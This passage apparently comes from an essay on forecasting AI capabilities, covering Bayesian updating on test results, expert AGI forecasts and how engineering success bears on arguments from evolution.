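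A good test of an AI system has the same effect on arguments from evolution or past inventions. Suppose two people give a 4% and a 20% chance that a system has some ability, because they favour different reference classes. The system then passes a test that it would be 1,000 times more likely to pass if it had the ability. Their estimates rise to 98% and 99.6%, so they now nearly agree. The prior matters more when the test is less convincing. For example, a high score on FrontierMath did not settle whether AI could do research, because the benchmark's problems have known answers, and Todd had expected a large gap between solving such problems and having new insights. There was much less reason for that doubt once AI solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

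Test results make the indirect arguments irrelevant only for the abilities tested. The panel's definition of AGI requires a system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In spring 2026, before the Navier–Stokes result, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that such a system exists. The institute reports that, if this happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The 80% is four times Davidson's central estimate for the same date. The definitions differ, but much of the gap probably reflects what people had seen AI do since 2020, which Davidson deliberately excluded from the calculation.

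The older arguments are still relevant to abilities that no system has yet shown. But we now also have the record of what machines have done, which is usually closer to the question than the number of habitable planets or the date of the first complex cells. Using that record also requires a judgement about similarity. Whether a proof about fluids is good evidence that AI could run a hospital for ten years depends on whether the two tasks belong in the same class.

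AI's success also doesn't show that the earlier arguments were strong. Suppose the visitor who watched the television programme that interviewed only lottery winners had concluded that the lottery was generous, and the published odds later proved the visitor right. The programme would still have been worthless as evidence. Similarly, someone who predicted capable machines because evolution produced humans may have reached a correct conclusion from weak evidence.

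Engineering results can, however, change our view of evolution. The person in the earlier example thought minds were equally likely to be easy or hard to evolve, and gave engineers a 90% chance of building them if they are easy to evolve and a 30% chance if they are hard. If engineers do build a human-level mind, that person should raise the probability that minds are easy to evolve from 50% to 75%. Moravec's argument goes in the opposite direction, from evolution to engineering.
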